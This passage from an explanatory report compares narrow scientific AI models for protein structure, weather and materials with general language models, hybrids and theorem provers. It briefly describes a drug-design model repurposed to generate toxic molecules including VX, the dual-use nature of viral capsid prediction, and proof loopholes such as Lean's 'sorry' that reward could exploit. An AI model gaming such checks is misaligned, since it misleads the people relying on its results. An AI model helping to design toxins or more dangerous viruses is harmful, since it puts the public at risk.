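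This makes pretraining the better place to separate capabilities, even though later training appears more selective. Rewarding only correct proofs may still improve any skill for which the base model already has the knowledge, possibly including hacking, which these experiments did not measure. If the model lacks the knowledge, the same rewards are much less likely to produce the skill. Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 35 billion parameters, and many of the experiments on later training used only Qwen models. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which even random rewards improved reasoning, often strongly in Qwen models but much less in others, so the transfer ratios may be higher for Qwen than for other models.

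## Protein, weather and materials models

Some of the most successful scientific models avoid the problem of training in one skill spreading to others, because their developers never trained them on general text. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far more accurately than earlier methods did, but it can't write a program, hold a conversation or pursue a goal. Models like it show that AI can advance a science without general ability. How far this approach can go depends on what made each success possible and how many other scientific problems share those features.

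### How AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring a single structure in a laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) reports that around 100,000 unique proteins had measured structures, compared with billions of known sequences. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system the paper describes, uses a protein's sequence to predict the position of every atom except the hydrogens.

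The first input is the order of the amino acids in the chain. Software then searches databases for related proteins and lines them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with a row for each protein and a column for each position in the chain. This table contains indirect evidence about shape, because columns that vary together tend to represent positions that are close in the folded protein. When two positions touch, a mutation at one often survives only alongside a matching mutation at the other. AlphaFold can also use the measured structures of similar proteins, if any exist.

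The first part of the network works on the alignment and a second table with an entry for every pair of positions. Information passes between the two tables in each of 48 blocks. Some of the calculations involve three positions at once, because distances have to be consistent. If position A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 5 from C, A and C can be at most 10 apart. The second part of the network treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece. It starts with all the pieces in the same place, then moves and rotates them into a three-dimensional structure. The result goes back through the whole network several times for refinement.

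Much of this design would be useless for any other task. Jumper and colleagues say the physical and geometric knowledge they built into the network helped it learn from limited data.

That data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures. Training reduced the distance between the predicted and true positions of the atoms. The researchers then used a trained network to predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of measured and predicted structures. The new network was considerably more accurate, although training on measured structures alone had already produced an accurate model.

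The decisive test was CASP14, the 2020 round of a competition held every two years. Its organisers use protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so entrants can't look up the answers. AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. Both figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of positions.

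AlphaFold 2's weaknesses show how much it relies on its inputs. Its accuracy fell substantially when the input alignment contained fewer than about 30 related sequences. It was also much less accurate for proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with different proteins, because it processed only one kind of chain at a time. Rothman points out in *Starting at Go* (2023) that the system built on decades of experimental work. A company can't replace that work just by buying more chips.

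### AlphaFold 3 and the protein models of 2026

AlphaFold 3 extended the method from proteins to nearly every type of molecule in the Protein Data Bank, including DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes two main changes. The network relies much less on the alignment, and a diffusion model replaces the part that moved rigid pieces. In training, the diffusion model learns to recover true atomic positions from positions with random noise added. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. This works for any molecule because the network no longer needs special rules for amino acids.

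The broader model outperformed strong specialised tools in all but one category, and it predicted single proteins more accurately than its predecessor. Breadth within biochemistry did no harm and may have helped, although the new design could also explain the gains. Some abilities peaked early in training and then declined while others were still improving, so the researchers changed how often each type of example appeared. This gave them some control over which abilities advanced, even though a single model handled all these molecules.

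AlphaFold 3 predicts a static structure, but proteins move. One family of proteins is open on its own and closed when a drug-like molecule binds, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases. It also sometimes predicts structure in parts of a protein that have none. In one set of tests, 4.4% of its predictions contained a molecule with the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one. On RNA, which has far fewer measured structures, it beat the best automated entry from the 2022 competition but not the best entry that had help from human experts.

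AlphaFold's successors are still specialised. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, announced IsoDDE. On the proteins and drug molecules least like its training examples, IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3. It also predicted how strongly a drug binds to its target better than the standard physics-based methods, at a fraction of the time and cost. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, reprinted from *Nature*, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi calls IsoDDE a major advance but adds that outsiders know nothing of the details. They can't tell, for instance, how much of the improvement came from data that only the company has. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed the open model Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential.

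ESMFold2, an open model from the research institute Biohub, works more like a language model. It builds on a "protein language" model trained on billions of proteins, according to *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026). Biohub used it to predict 1.1 billion structures and to design new antibodies, a high proportion of which worked in the laboratory. Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist, questions how well it handles proteins very different from known ones, which was a weakness of the first version. ESMFold2 is relevant to selective advancement because it shows that a language-model method can produce a narrow model if the "language" it is trained on is narrow.

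Specialised software also came first in several categories of CASP17, the most recent round of the competition, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report from China's Xinhua news agency. The system, entered by a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin, runs several prediction programs side by side, compares the structures they propose and picks the best. General coding agents can now predict structures reasonably well, but their accuracy drops sharply without sequence and structure databases, according to *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026).

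### Learning to step the weather forward

Traditional forecasts come from supercomputers that solve the equations of atmospheric physics. AI weather models instead learn from past weather data how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Their main source of training data is ERA5, an archive from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 is a reanalysis, meaning ECMWF combined historical observations with a physical model to estimate the weather for every hour and everywhere on Earth, including places with no instruments.

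GraphCast, which Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, developed at Google, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours from now. If *X*ₜ is the state at step *t* and *f* is the neural network, then

*X*ₜ₊₁ = *X*ₜ + *f*(*X*ₜ, *X*ₜ₋₁)

The prediction then becomes part of the input for the next step, and 40 steps make a ten-day forecast. Each state has 227 values, such as temperature and wind at various heights, for each of about a million points on the globe. The network passes information between neighbouring points and, through longer links, between distant ones.

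Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on weather data from 1979 to 2017 to reduce its average squared error. They first scored its forecasts one step ahead and later up to 12 steps ahead, which improved its longer forecasts. They tested it on 2018 data against HRES, ECMWF's best single forecast. GraphCast was more accurate on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead, and took less than a minute to produce a forecast. Most of the exceptions were in the stratosphere, where errors had counted least in training. Without the two highest levels, GraphCast did significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining combinations.

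Squared error rewards blurred forecasts. If a storm could pass either north or south of a city, a blurred average of the two paths scores better than a sharp forecast that turns out wrong, although no storm looks like the average. A physical model doesn't blur its forecasts this way, so the comparison with GraphCast could have been unfair to it. Lam and colleagues therefore blurred both sets of forecasts by whatever amount gave each the lowest error, and GraphCast still did better on 88.0% of the targets.

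*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model to represent the uncertainty in weather forecasts. The model starts each 12-hour step from random noise and refines it into a possible state of the atmosphere. Different noise leads to different plausible weather, so running the model 50 times gives 50 possible forecasts and a rough probability for any event.

A set of forecasts needs a score that rewards honest uncertainty. Price and colleagues used one that, for forecasts *x* and the actual value *y*, is

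score = average |*x*ᵢ − *y*| − ½ × average |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|

where the second average covers all pairs of forecasts and lower scores are better. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees. Two forecasts of 18 and 22 are each wrong by 2, but they differ from each other, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1. Two forecasts of 22 are also wrong by 2 but get no credit for uncertainty, so they score 2. On this measure, GenCast did significantly better than ECMWF's set of 50 physical forecasts on 97.4% of 1,320 targets in 2019, a year left out of its training.

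These models also transfer what they learn, but only within meteorology. GraphCast was not trained specifically to track tropical cyclones, yet it tracked them better than HRES from 18 hours to almost five days ahead. It also improved forecasts of atmospheric rivers, the narrow bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to the American west coast, by 10% to 25%. Both phenomena follow from the winds, pressures and humidity that it already predicts.

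### Weather models in daily use

ECMWF now runs its own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside its physical one. The first version went into operation in February 2025. A version that produces 51 forecasts at a time followed in July and outperforms physical models by up to 20% on some measures, according to ECMWF (2025). Operational use is stronger evidence than a test on past years, because forecasters depend on the results every day.

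ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS's errors are 5% to 15% lower than the physical model's for most variables. AIFS is also much better at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones, but it tends to underestimate their strength. Its grid cells are about 31 kilometres across, compared with 9 for the physical model. ECMWF still considers the physical model indispensable for fine detail and for the links between the atmosphere and the rest of the Earth system. In May 2026, the centre upgraded both systems and added waves and snow cover to AIFS (ECMWF, 2026).

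The same upgrade exposed a weakness in GraphCast and three other AI models from outside developers, which ECMWF had been running as an experiment. All four started their forecasts from the physical system's estimate of current conditions, and the upgrade changed that estimate. Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) explain in *Farewell to the external AI models* that ECMWF stopped running the models because of the effect on their performance. A narrow model can therefore outperform the system that supplies its data and still depend on it. Lam and colleagues had warned of this when they wrote that their method should not replace traditional forecasting.

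Developers are trying to reduce this dependence and to forecast further ahead. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental system that forecasts directly from satellite, aircraft and weather-station readings, without a physical estimate of the atmosphere. Snell's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) reports on another experimental ECMWF model, which looks up to six weeks ahead.

Google released a cyclone model that anyone can download and that can give an extra day of warning, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). It then released WeatherNext 3 in September 2026, which Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3* page describes as the first global weather model to generate forecasts every hour of the day. WeatherNext 3 supplies forecasts to Search, Maps and the general assistant Gemini, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext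 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). An assistant can thus give users good weather forecasts made by a separate, narrow model, much as Drexler imagined.

### Proposing crystals and checking them by calculation

Materials science has a less direct test of success. A new crystal might make a better battery or solar cell, but first it has to be stable, meaning it won't break down into other compounds. Researchers estimate stability with density functional theory, an approximate way of solving the equations of quantum mechanics. They compare the crystal's energy with the lowest energy of any mixture of known crystals that contains the same elements in the same proportions. Suppose a new crystal has an energy of −1.00 units per atom, and the lowest-energy mixture has −0.95. The crystal counts as stable because breaking down would take energy. If somebody later finds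 a mixture at −1.02, the crystal no longer counts as stable.

Before GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, such calculations had identified about 48,000 stable crystals, according to *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*. GNoME speeds up the search with a loop. One program proposes candidates, for example by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network predicts their energies and discards the unpromising ones. Density functional theory then gives a more reliable energy for the rest, and these results become training data for the next round. The system's predictions determine what it learns from next, so this is a form of active learning, like the halving procedure in Gwern's argument. After six rounds, more than 80% of the complete structures that the network selected were stable, up from less than 6% at the start.

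GNoME found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with previously known materials. Reviews such as *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials* cite this figure, but only about 381,000 of the crystals were still stable when also compared with the other new ones.

MatterGen, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, generates crystals to fit chosen properties, whereas GNoME screens a long list of candidates. It is a diffusion model that starts with random elements in random positions and gradually turns them into a plausible crystal. Its developers first trained it on about 608,000 stable structures from databases of calculations, then fine-tuned it to target properties such as magnetism or stiffness. In a laboratory test, they asked it for a material with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, and the sample they made measured 169.

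### Disputes over new materials

In 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. Some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use, and others were minor variations on known materials. Google DeepMind stood by the paper and replied that other scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted crystals independently. This supports the claim that the predictions are physically realistic, but it does less to show that they are useful, and crystals that others had already made are poor evidence of novelty.

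A second dispute concerns the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its software chooses a recipe for a target material, and robots mix the powders, heat them and measure the product with X-rays. If the result is poor, the software adjusts the recipe and tries again. In 2023, its developers announced that the lab had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days.

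Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Their main objection was that the calculations used to predict the materials assume perfect order. In many of the predicted crystals, two metals occupy separate positions in a regular pattern, but in real materials they often share the same positions at random. A well-known disordered compound can therefore look like a new ordered one, and the critics thought this had happened in about two-thirds of the claimed successes. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, conceded that a person could analyse the measurements better than the software had, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do.

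The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt raised a similar objection to MatterGen's laboratory test, arguing that the material was a disordered compound known since 1972 and already in the training data.

These criticisms cast little doubt on the models' ability to predict the results of quantum-mechanical calculations. The critics object that those calculations give the energy of an idealised crystal, and a low energy doesn't make a crystal new, easy to produce or useful. AlphaFold had a better test because researchers compared its predictions with new laboratory measurements of exactly what biologists wanted to know.

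### What made the narrow models possible

The table compares the models by what they learned from, what they produce and how their developers could check the answers.

| Model | Data | Output | Check | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Measured structures and related sequences | Positions of atoms in a protein | New laboratory measurements | Show how the protein moves |
| GraphCast | 39 years of reanalysis | Weather six hours later | Reanalysis of later years | Estimate current conditions from raw observations |
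| GenCast | 40 years of reanalysis | Possible weather 12 hours later | Reanalysis of later years | Estimate current conditions from raw observations |
| GNoME | Calculated energies of crystals | Energy of a proposed crystal | Quantum-mechanical calculation | Tell whether the crystal would be useful |
| MatterGen | Calculated stable crystals | A crystal with chosen properties | Quantum-mechanical calculation | Explain how to make the crystal |

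In all five cases, people had already given a scientific problem a fixed type of input and output. This let developers build knowledge of the problem into the network, such as the geometry of triangles in AlphaFold or the shape of the globe in GraphCast.

These models also had plenty of measured or simulated data, and they did worse where it was scarce. AlphaFold 2 was less accurate on proteins with few known relatives, and AlphaFold 3 was less accurate on RNA. The main results for GraphCast and GenCast leave out rainfall because their developers didn't trust ERA5's rainfall data.

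Finally, each model had a clear score that a computer could calculate without human judgement. Such a score makes training possible, but it also determines what the model becomes good at. GraphCast was weakest in the part of the atmosphere that counted least in its score, and GNoME became very good at finding low-energy crystals, whether or not they were useful.

Under these conditions, the models were small and needed little computing power to train. GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters and AlphaFold 2 has about 93 million. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller language models in the pruning experiments, has more than 200 times as many as GraphCast. Training GraphCast took 32 chips about four weeks, or roughly 900 chip-days. A single AlphaFold 2 model took about 700 chip-days, and GenCast took about 160. A low-end estimate for pretraining a leading language model is 10,000 chips for three weeks,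 or 210,000 chip-days. That is more than 200 times GraphCast's total, and newer chips also do more work per day.

These figures leave out the resources used to produce the training data. Narrow models take few resources to train partly because others have already produced most of the data. Laboratories spent decades measuring proteins, and ECMWF produced ERA5 by running a physical model over decades of past weather. For GNoME, however, calculating energies was part of the training loop.

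Narrow models also rely on research into general ones. AlphaFold uses attention, a way of weighing the relations between positions that had already succeeded in language processing. One of its training tasks, filling in hidden parts of the alignment, comes from the language model BERT. GenCast combines attention with diffusion, which developers had used to generate images and video. It is therefore easier to train a model separately than to advance the underlying methods that way. A better way to train protein models might improve chatbots too, although in these examples the ideas moved in the other direction.

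### Scientific work that lacks these conditions

Some problems meet all but one of the conditions. Drug researchers can specify the goal, a molecule that helps patients, and a clinical trial gives a fairly clear answer about whether they have reached it. But trials are slow and expensive, so there are few results to learn from, and companies don't publish all of their data. Isomorphic Labs writes that predicting structures was not enough for drug discovery, and that researchers also need accurate models of many other properties, which must work together. Weather forecasts for three or four weeks ahead have the same data and scores as forecasts for tomorrow, but ECMWF says they remain very challenging because small uncertainties about today's weather grow so large by then.

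Other work has no fixed output. A scientist who chooses a research question, invents a concept or explains why an experiment failed doesn't pick from a known set of answers, and colleagues may disagree for years about whether the result was any good. No archive contains millions of research questions paired with reliable scores. Much of social science and history also lacks this kind of data, and events there rarely repeat under similar conditions.

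Scientists can sometimes break a large problem into pieces, some of which suit a narrow model. Drug researchers can use AlphaFold to answer one question they often ask, but it doesn't discover drugs. People still have to notice that the question matters, interpret the answer and decide what to do next. If they keep doing this work, science can gain a great deal from narrow models, but only at the speed of human researchers. Automating that work too would require something much closer to a general scientist. The A-Lab automates a small part of it and so has some agency, but it isn't general, because it chooses only among recipes for making powders.

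### Narrow models can still be hazardous

A narrow model lacks a general model's bundle of skills, but its one skill may be dangerous. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had changed a drug-design model to reward molecules that were likely to be toxic instead of penalising them. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers made none of them, and an attacker would still have had to obtain ingredients and carry out difficult chemistry without the model's help.

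Knowledge of toxicity is dual-use because it helps a company avoid harmful drugs and an attacker find them. Similarly, a model that designs proteins to bind to a cancer target might also help design a harmful protein. Developers can narrow a model further by leaving out some training data, as Evo 2's developers did with the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Otherwise, the main safeguard is control over who uses the model. Isomorphic Labs keeps IsoDDE to itself and its partners, while Biohub has made ESMFold2 fully open.

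## General language models on the same scientific tasks

General-purpose language models can now attempt many of the predictions that scientists built narrow models to make. If the general models become better than the narrow ones, anyone who wants the best predictions will also get a model that can program and act as an agent. But narrow models may keep their lead, or general models may use them as tools. Each of these three outcomes already occurs in some part of science, and which one depends a good deal on how much data the field has.

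### Predicting from a few measurements

Ostarkov, Semakin and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks*, note that most research decisions in chemistry rest on fewer than 100 data points. They compared three general models with 11 chemical models trained on large collections of molecular structures. For each of six properties, they drew 100 molecules at random, supplied the known values for 60 and tested the models on the other 40. They fitted the chemical models to the 60 examples, whereas the general models only received them in a prompt.

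The table shows the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the best chemical model. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Property | GPT-6 Astra | Best chemical model |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Energy of the lowest empty orbital | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Energy released on entering water | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Solubility in water | 0.92 | −4.66 |
| Preference for fat over water | 0.60 | 0.28 |
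| Whether it blocks the enzyme BACE1 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The chemical models were fairly weak baselines on the first five properties. Ostarkov and colleagues also tested a standard set of hand-designed molecular features, combined with a model pretrained on tables of data. This combination scored 0.70 on the orbital energy and 0.86 on the energy of entering water, better than any chemical model but well behind Astra.

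Memory may explain some of the general models' success, because the molecules came from well-known public datasets. To check, the researchers shuffled the 60 known values so that they no longer matched the molecules. The general models still predicted unexpectedly well, especially Claude Opus 5.5. They may have memorised the answers, but a good chemist would also ignore nonsensical examples and reason from the structure, so the result doesn't show whether the models were remembering or reasoning.

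The chemical models caught up when they had more data. With 1,000 known orbital energies, Astra scored 0.93 and the best chemical model scored 0.91. With 10,000, one chemical model reached 0.97. Astra had no score at that size, and supplying so many examples in a prompt becomes impractical. A fitted chemical model can also screen molecules in large batches.

General knowledge therefore seems to replace some of the data that a narrow model would need. The chemical models had learned which molecules exist, while the general models had also been trained on text about how molecules behave. If this holds elsewhere, a policy of advancing only narrow models would slow progress only a little in fields like weather forecasting, which have decades of records, but much more in fields where each measurement takes weeks.

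### Proteins, RNA and viral shells

Anthropic has tested its general models on biological sequences with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. In one test, a model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell, or capsid, will assemble properly. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, using only its own reasoning, outperformed ESM-2, a language model trained on proteins, as did every Claude model it tested from Sonnet 4.6 onwards. Dyno had never published the sequences, so the models couldn't have memorised the results.

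Anthropic also says that it did not explicitly train its models for this task. The capsid result is therefore good evidence of bundling, although the training data presumably included a good deal of virology. The skill is also dual-use, since a better understanding of viral shells could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

However, ESM-2 is a weak baseline. *ProteinGym*, a public benchmark, ranks methods by how well they predict the effects of mutations. According to *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026), one version of ESM-2 ranks 45th, and its predictions have an average correlation of 0.41 with laboratory measurements. The top-ranked method reaches 0.52, and the paper's own method reaches 0.56. Both use information about a protein's structure and evolution as well as its sequence. Anthropic compared its models only with a basic application of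 ESM-2, so the capsid test doesn't show that they would beat the best specialised methods.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports scores on a harder selection from the same benchmark, so they can't be compared directly with the specialists' figures. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 37% and Opus 5 scored 48%. On a separate protein design test, the score doubled from 21% to 42.5%. The four Claude models ranked in the same order on both tests and on an organic chemistry test. As with other test scores, this could be because gains in one area transferred to the others or because developers worked on each area in parallel.

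A second test with Dyno concerns RNA. The model receives some sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of others and proposes new sequences. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5's average prediction score was above the 90th percentile of the human scores, and Anthropic found that its successor, Mythos 5.1, did about as well. The models had two hours and a chip to build a narrow model, much as the human participants did, rather than competing against one.

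Outperforming AlphaFold 2 does not show that a general model has overtaken specialised ones, because AlphaFold 2 dates from 2021 and its specialised successors are considerably more accurate. Some commentators have still concluded from such comparisons that specialised models are obsolete. TecStudio's *Anthropic lança Mythos 5.2, versão avançada do Fable que supera AlphaFold2* (2026), for example, reports that Mythos 5.2 outperforms AlphaFold 2 at modelling viral capsids, under a headline about biology in general.

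Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, disputes the conclusion for another reason. In an outside benchmark, leading general models had beaten the best automated methods from the early CASP competitions, which long predate AlphaFold. Ouyang tested Mythos 5.1 with stricter checks for memorisation and argues that such models remember proteins instead of working out their shapes. AlphaFold 2 also relies on known relatives of a protein, so some use of past examples is not a flaw in itself, but a model that depends entirely on memory will be of little use for a protein unlike any in its training data.

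### Questions that need interpretation

Comparisons on broader scientific questions have produced mixed results. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested whether models could combine images of experimental evidence with details of the experiment. Four models with extra scientific training averaged 25.0%, compared with 37.3% for 24 general models. The models also differed in size and in the rest of their training, so the gap may have little to do with the extra scientific training.

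*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, found instead that small specialised models often outperform much larger general ones. One explanation it offers is that developers can train a specialised model against answers that are definitely right or wrong. Publication bias may exaggerate the trend, since researchers are more likely to write about their specialised model if it outperforms general ones. The two findings are compatible if specialised training helps more with well-defined tasks than with interpreting unfamiliar experiments.

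*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compared six models across several sciences and found that good scientific reasoning doesn't guarantee good predictions. When the models had to write their own answers, they did worse in chemistry and physics than in other fields. Narrow predictors are therefore still useful, even in a laboratory that uses the best general model.

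### Scientific models on a general base

Many developers now combine the two approaches by training a general language model further on scientific data. Cell2Sentence-Scale, from Google and Yale University, builds on Google's general model Gemma and represents each cell as a list of its genes in order of activity. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, made its chemistry model ether0 by applying reinforcement learning to a general model from the French company Mistral.

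Such hybrids can match specialised methods on a wide range of tasks. SciReasoner, described in *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026), covers chemistry, materials science and biology. It equalled or beat the specialised method on 26 of the 33 tasks that had one, and it outperformed leading general models on 75 of 86 tasks.

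To measure what the general base contributes, a researcher would train two models on the same scientific data and vary only the base. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports a comparison close to this, in which a much larger general model was trained on the data behind an older biology model, Biology-Instruction. The score for predicting how brightly a protein glows rose from 2.6 to 78.1, and the score for identifying an enzyme's function from 19.8 to 72.7.

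The developers credit both the larger size and the stronger general reasoning, but the experiment can't separate their effects. They had also rewritten the data in more fluent language, which may make a large difference for a language model. The older model's score of 2.6 suggests that it had barely learned the first task, so the size of that gain is weak evidence of how much a competent specialist would benefit.

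*FrontierMat* (2026) made the reverse comparison, keeping the base model and adding specialised training. A general model with 35 billion parameters scored 36.7% on a set of research problems in materials science. After training in that field, it scored 55.4%, about level with GPT-6 Astra at 53.7%. This is a form of selective advancement, since the developers roughly matched a frontier model in one subject without starting from one. But a hybrid starts with all its base model's abilities, including programming, so it lacks the safety that AlphaFold gets from being limited to molecules.

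### General models that operate narrow ones

In an "AI scientist" system, a general model plans an investigation, runs the software and interprets the results. It often leaves the predictions to narrow models. A protein-design project that Anthropic published in August 2026 shows one way to divide the work.

The project aimed to design small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, which is how many drugs work. People chose the targets, and most were proteins that other groups had already studied. According to Shanehsazzadeh's (2026) technical report, people also wrote the practical knowledge the project needed into one long prompt. The prompt did not specify where on any target a protein should attach.

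Two general models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, then worked for 24 to 48 hours with no human input on design decisions. They researched each target, chose where on it the protein should attach, and decided which publicly available narrow models to run and in what order. The narrow models generated protein shapes, found amino-acid sequences to fit them, and predicted how each design would sit against its target. The general models used those predictions to revise the designs and choose which to submit. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins.

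Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs (about 27%) attached to their targets, with at least one success on 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic gives 10% to 15% as the typical rate. On a protein called RBX1, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs worked in one setting, compared with 3.7% of the entries in a public competition, and its top-ranked design attached more tightly than the winning entry.

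These comparisons aren't closely matched, because each target was allowed up to 2,500 hours of computing on advanced chips, more than most protein designers can afford. The new proteins are also only a first step towards a drug. Still, laboratory tests confirmed them, and neither kind of model could have produced them alone in the same way, because the narrow models could not choose a site or detect a failed approach, and the general models relied on the narrow ones for detailed predictions.

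General models can also improve narrow ones. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes a general research model that, in under four weeks, made more than 30 open biology models run about four times as fast. In a genomics project, Mythos 5 designed and trained a small model to match cells that do the same job in different species. According to Anthropic, the small model outperformed one 100 times larger that was recently published in *Science*.

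### How much of science this leaves to people

If scientific progress is limited mainly by choosing problems and interpreting results, narrow predictors can advance only part of science. Automating the rest would take general models, which come with many other skills. Current general models can do only some of this work. Anthropic says Mythos 5 was its first model to consistently produce novel and compelling hypotheses, and its scientists preferred these to hypotheses from its Opus models about 80% of the time. That comparison was with weaker models, so it doesn't show how the hypotheses compare with those of human scientists. An independent laboratory's study supported one of the Mythos 5 hypotheses, about a bacterial protein. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 on biological and chemical problems found that it rarely produced new ideas, tended to settle on the same design however they phrased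 the request, and built on a user's framing of a problem when it should have challenged it.

Skill at prediction doesn't guarantee skill at running a project either. Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on most of the capsid and RNA measures. But when Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and an early version of Opus 5 to plan a protein-design project and deliver 30 designs within a day, only Mythos 5 succeeded. The early Opus 5 failed in both of its attempts, once with 17 unranked designs and once with none, because it repeatedly got stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few to establish a general pattern, but they suggest that developers could advance scientific prediction somewhat faster than the ability to manage research.

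The opposing view is that people can choose the questions and interpret the results themselves. In *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*, Han, Narain and colleagues used AlphaFold 2 and a related model to predict how viral proteins pair up in 23 families of viruses that matter to human health. Without needing a general model, the scientists chose the question, grouped about 8,000 confident predictions into 1,598 types, found that 471 resembled nothing in the archive of measured structures, and worked out which findings could help with vaccines and antiviral drugs.

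The main drawback of this approach is the time it takes. In one exercise, teams of one biologist and one expert in language models used Mythos 5 to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. They had 16 hours, and expert graders estimated that the plans would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist outperformed all three teams that had one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the teams with specialists did slightly better, so the advantage of expertise had shrunk but perhaps not disappeared.

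A society might accept slower scientific progress in return for fewer hazardous AI skills, particularly in fields where narrow models already do well. It could also let a few supervised laboratories use general models to build narrow ones, and release only the narrow ones. Most scientists would then get better predictors without access to a general model, but someone would still have to develop the general model and keep it secure.

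## Theorem provers and their dependence on general language models

Mathematics should be one of the easiest subjects to advance separately. It has a formal language for problems and answers, and a computer can check a proof without a laboratory or a human judge. Its main disadvantage compared with protein structures or weather is a lack of data, because people have written very few proofs in a form that a computer can check. Most developers have used general language models to help fill this gap. If they could do without that help, someone could build an excellent AI mathematician that can't do much else.

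### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a formally written proof. The one most AI developers use is Lean, which is also a programming language. Its users maintain Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and proved theorems. This is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line states that if two statements P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true, and it names the assumption *h*. The second line proves this by taking the second half of *h*, which proves Q, and then the first half, which proves P. If the halves were in their original order, Lean would report an error, because the first position requires a proof of Q.

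People usually write longer proofs with tactics, which are commands that change what remains to be proved. One tactic might split a goal into two cases, and another might solve an inequality. Lean converts the tactics into a full logical argument, and a small program called the kernel checks it.

The kernel can provide rewards for reinforcement learning. It takes little compute to run, always gives the same result for the same proof, and is unaffected by confident prose. It also needs no answer key, so a system can practise on any statement written in Lean, including ones that nobody has proved. The maths experiments by Huan and colleagues instead rewarded correct final answers. That method works only when somebody knows the answer, and it can reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer.

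However, Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, and a flawless proof of a mistranslated problem doesn't solve the original one. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) claims that checking completely eliminates specious reasoning, but this is true only of the steps in a proof. Developers also have to close loopholes, such as Lean's "sorry" command, which lets an author leave a gap to fill later. And a system earns no reward until it completes a proof, so it needs a supply of problems that it can sometimes solve.

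### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-documented attempt to use this reward on a large scale. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its 3-billion-parameter network, which reads the current state of a proof, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain.

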